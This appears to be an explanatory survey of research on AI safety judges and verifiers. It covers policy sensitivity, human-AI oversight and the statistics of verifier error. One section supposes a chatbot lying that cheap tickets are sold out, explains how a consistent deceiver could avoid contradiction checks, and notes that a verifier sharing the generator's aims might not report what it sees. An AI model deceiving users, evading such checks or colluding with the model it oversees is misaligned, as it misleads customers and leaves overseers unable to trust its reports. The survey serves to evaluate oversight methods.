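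These were hard cases, because the first judge had already filtered out the obvious refusals. The four judges, all from 2024, would probably do better on ordinary outputs. The study also can't show how many harmful replies the first judge accepted, because people labelled only the replies it had flagged.

Agreement between the judges was not a reliable sign that they were right. On some kinds of request they agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. One judge was right on 54% of all replies but only 17% of those that the other three all misjudged.

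Judges seem to do better when they can compare an agent's actions with a record. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) tested them on single errors in simulated work with patient records. Combining six judges raised their score for distinguishing unsafe actions from correct ones only slightly, from 0.81 to 0.85, because the judges made largely the same mistakes. Small failures are harder to notice than large ones. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on office work, judges caught 82% of the runs that missed at least four requirements but only 32% of those that missed one, and most failed runs missed just one.

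### Rewording the policy

A safety judge often works from a written policy, and its verdict should depend on the policy's meaning, not its wording. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested whether this holds, using records of agents' actions. They restructured the policy's sentences, replaced words with equivalents, or moved the exceptions to the front. Three annotators had to agree that each new version meant the same as the original.

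A judge may also give different verdicts on the same prompt. The researchers measured how often this happened and subtracted that rate from the rate of changes after a rewording. For comparison, they replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, which should change many verdicts.

| Judge | Verdict changes, identical prompt | Extra changes, all three rewordings | Extra changes, exceptions moved | Changes, strict to lenient |
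|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

In Weng and colleagues' figures, the lenient policy changed several times as many verdicts as any rewording did. These figures don't support their conclusion that the judges react to real and cosmetic changes with comparable strength. Still, a rewording effect of 9.1% is large enough to matter when a developer compares two models whose safety scores differ by a few points.

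GPT-5.6-sol, the strongest judge in the test, changed its verdicts no more often after a rewording than when it read the same prompt again. The researchers still rate it "fragile", partly because 31% of its changes were on clear cases under rewordings that kept the meaning. But random changes would fall in that group 30% of the time, because half the cases were clear and three of the five kinds of rewording kept the meaning. The judge's main weakness seems to be that its verdicts on clear cases vary at all, whatever the wording.

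### Policies that conflict with training

Judges may also ignore a policy that conflicts with what they learned in training. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested how 13 judges classified users' requests as safe or unsafe under different policies. One policy treated any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another treated even neutral questions about a sensitive subject as unsafe. On requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts on average, although the new policies required them to change more than 15%. Leaving the policy out of the prompt made almost no difference to their accuracy.

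The judges could follow the policies better than this suggests. When the researchers replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2" but kept the same definitions, the judges adapted more than twice as well. Most also correctly applied an absurd policy under which only ball sports were unsafe.

This is compatible with the large effect of the lenient policy in the study by Weng and colleagues, because the two studies tested different changes. Alloula and colleagues changed which subjects counted as unsafe, while Weng and colleagues only loosened a familiar standard and chose half their cases because people judged them differently under a strict and a lenient reading.

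Suppose a railway company forbids its chatbot to tell anyone which train another passenger takes. An AI judge may accept an answer that reveals this because it looks like ordinary travel information. The company would then have a record of checks passed by the judge's standard rather than its own.

Giving a judge missing facts worked better than giving it a new standard. When Alloula and colleagues explained recent slang and events that probably weren't in the judges' training data, the average F1 score rose by 0.06. Explaining regional terms didn't consistently help, probably because most judges could already interpret them.

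### Advice that may or may not be safe

Some outputs are hard to judge because people haven't settled what "safe" means for them. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) reports how six AI judges, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, assessed GPT-4o-mini's replies to two groups of requests. The first group covered regulated advice, such as financial advice, and automated decisions about people, while the second covered violence, crime and similar subjects.

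The judges agreed on whether a reply in English was safe 74% of the time for advice and 92% for violence. Judges that call most replies safe will often agree by chance, so the researchers also used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Alpha was 0.60 for violence and −0.04 for advice. Haiku rejected most of the advice on the grounds that a model should not give it, while the other judges accepted most of it.

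The study has no human labels, so it doesn't show which judges were right, but its results contain contradictions that can be detected without labels. Gemini accepted one English reply but rejected its Hindi translation for lacking a warning that the English version also lacked. Developers can use such pairs to check whether a judge is consistent.

### Can consistency reveal a lie?

Fluri and colleagues tested chess programs and forecasts for contradictions. They suggested that consistency checks might also expose dishonest models, because a liar has to make each new answer fit the earlier ones, which takes more effort than telling the truth. Police use the same idea when they question suspects separately.

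Suppose a railway's chatbot has learned to sell expensive tickets by saying saver tickets have sold out. A tester asks in one conversation whether a saver ticket is available, and in another how many are left. If the chatbot answers "no" to the first question and "twelve" to the second, it has contradicted itself.

But a capable deceiver could avoid the contradiction by answering every question as if the saver tickets had sold out. It wouldn't need to remember earlier conversations, because the same false premise would produce matching answers each time. A chatbot that honestly relied on an outdated booking record would give the same answers, and a checker could find the error in either case only by looking at the current record.

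A contradiction is also weak evidence of dishonesty. GPT-4 often contradicted itself on forecasts it had no evident reason to lie about, and better models still give varying answers to easy questions. The check is most useful when deceptive models contradict themselves much more often than honest ones. If 90% of honest models and 60% of deceptive ones passed, a pass would raise the odds of honesty by half. If deceptive models were good enough to pass 90% of the time too, a pass would leave those odds unchanged.

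Using another model as the verifier doesn't necessarily solve this, since a verifier that shares the generator's aims may not report what it sees.

### People with AI help

Developers could instead have people make the final decision, with help from AI. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe or a model had lied. They took the most common answer of three people as the human verdict. Sampura Research led the study, and its authors include one researcher at Stanford and one at AISI.

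In one condition, people saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet in random order, each with a short reason but without the model's confidence. In the other condition, Gemini split the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about.

| | People alone | With Sonnet's answers | With Gemini's subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
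| Questions that Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | – |
| Questions that Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | – | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed because the help made people more accurate on questions the model got right, by 7.3 points with Sonnet and 11.5 with Gemini, and less accurate on those it got wrong. The loss matters more for oversight, because a reviewer who agrees with a correct model adds nothing. People working alone were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all 3,957 questions. With Sonnet's help, people were right and Sonnet was wrong on about 7%.

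Showing alternatives did not prevent this. In a set of questions about lying, when Sonnet preferred a wrong answer but the list also included a right one, people choosing from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. On detailed unsafe plans, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet and to 84.9% with Gemini.

The study doesn't prove that the help caused the decline, because the researchers have no record of assigning people to the conditions at random. They also identified the model's errors from answers it gave on its own, which may differ from the advice people saw. On some factual questions, the model could search the web when it answered on its own but not when it helped people.

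Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes a randomised experiment in which more than 1,300 teachers were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade when they believed an AI had given it. In AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, researchers report that nurses could not reliably tell when AI predictions about patients were wrong, and that lack of effort did not explain this. *Toward Human AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* found that when a model was unsure, showing people its top two answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, but mainly because they adopted its correct suggestions.

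An extra check can also make the next reviewer less careful. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), reviewers checked briefs for a client, and 30% of the drafts contained a wrong figure. When their prompt gave the error rate as 3%, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of the briefs. When it gave the true rate, they always looked something up, and no wrong figure reached the client. A label such as "passed the safety check" could have the same effect as the false 3% rate.

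People may still have something to add. In the study by Shi and colleagues, people's errors correlated less with a model's (0.41) than Sonnet's did with Gemini's (0.60). If someone could always tell whether to trust the people or Sonnet, accuracy would reach 78.0%, up from 65.3% for Sonnet alone. But the researchers tried 260 combinations of data, models and confidence measures, and even the best selection rule for each was on average 0.3 points worse than always using the more accurate source. They suggest showing people evidence without the model's verdict, which worked better in earlier research, or asking for people's judgment first, as Ghanem also recommends.

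### Testing a verifier before relying on it

A developer can measure how much evidence a pass provides by running the verifier on known errors. These should be the generator's own errors on the same task. *Counting the Bandages* warns that tests with planted errors can overstate how many errors a reviewer catches, and a weaker model's mistakes are often easier to spot.

The labels should come from a source independent of the verifier, such as experts or official records. They must also cover outputs the verifier accepted, because those include the errors that the dashboard in Rajput and colleagues' study missed.

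Suppose the verifier rejects all $n$ known errors in the test. Its false acceptance rate may still be above zero, because a verifier with a rate of $a$ rejects all $n$ with probability $(1-a)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

$$a_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Known errors, all rejected | Highest plausible false acceptance rate |
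|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

To show that a checker wrongly accepts fewer than 1% of errors, a developer needs to test it on about 300 errors and find no false acceptances. If there is one false acceptance, the test needs about 470 errors in total.

Finding 300 errors can be the hardest part. If a generator is wrong one time in a hundred, someone has to label about 30,000 random outputs to find that many. The plan in *Counting the Bandages* was to compare planted errors with natural ones, but the model that drafted the briefs made no natural errors in 140 attempts.

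The bound also covers only errors like those in the test. A random sample of 300 errors has a 22% chance of missing a kind that makes up one in 200 errors, and that kind might be the most harmful. If the developer switches to a stronger generator or trains the generator against the verifier, or if users start looking for ways past the check, the errors change and the test has to be repeated.

The same measurements can correct a safety score. If a verifier accepts a share $A$ of all outputs, the true share of unsafe outputs is

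$$w = \frac{1-b-A}{1-b-a}$$

A verifier that accepts 30% of unsafe outputs and rejects 5% of safe ones will reject 11.5% of all outputs when 10% are unsafe. If it really rejects only 3% of safe outputs, an overall rejection rate of 11.5% means that 12.7% are unsafe, so small errors in the measured error rates matter. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates both error rates on a small labelled sample and allows for their uncertainty when testing whether a model meets a standard.

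### How many human labels can a judge save?

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that corrected verdicts from an AI judge can give a more precise estimate than a limited number of human labels alone. The advantage is greatest when the judge is accurate and about half the outputs are good. In safety tests, the split can be far from even, since a well-behaved model may produce very few unsafe outputs.

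Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on the savings. Suppose a developer wants to know how often a model is right, and has a few outputs with true labels and many more with only a judge's verdict. The developer can average the judge's verdicts and then use the labelled outputs to estimate and subtract the judge's bias. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. Even with unlimited verdicts, the best unbiased method makes each true label worth at most

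$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels. The theorem states that if the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the model's outputs are, $\rho^2$ cannot exceed one half. The judge can then save at most half of the true labels. If 1,000 would have been enough without a judge, the developer still needs at least 500.

Suppose a model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 outputs, and a judge rejects all 100 but also rejects 100 correct ones. The model and the judge are each right 90% of the time. The squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels, $\rho^2$, is 0.44, so a true label used with the judge's verdicts is as informative as 1.8 true labels alone. The developer therefore needs 556 true labels instead of 1,000 to estimate the model's error rate with the same precision. Half of the judge's rejections are false alarms, but the developer can only learn that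 from true labels.

A judge can agree with the ground truth at a high rate without being able to tell right outputs from wrong ones. If a model is right 99% of the time, a judge that accepts a random 99.9% of the model's outputs will agree with the truth about 99% of the time, but its verdicts give no information about which outputs are wrong. High agreement can also hide bias. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 99% agreement can reliably rank two models only if their true scores differ by more than two points.

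In the experiments, the savings were usually smaller than the limit. On MMLU and on a test of chatbot replies, adding the judge's verdicts made each label worth less than two labels alone, except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts increased the savings slightly, but not beyond the limit when the judge was weaker than the model it judged.

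The theorem applies to estimates of a model's average performance from outputs the developer picks at random, so a judge that saves few expert labels may still be a useful filter. The limit also loosens when judging an answer is easier than producing it. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model can reduce the number of expert labels needed to as little as a quarter. But the same mathematics applies to human labellers, so hiring people less accurate than the model would not avoid the need for expert labels.
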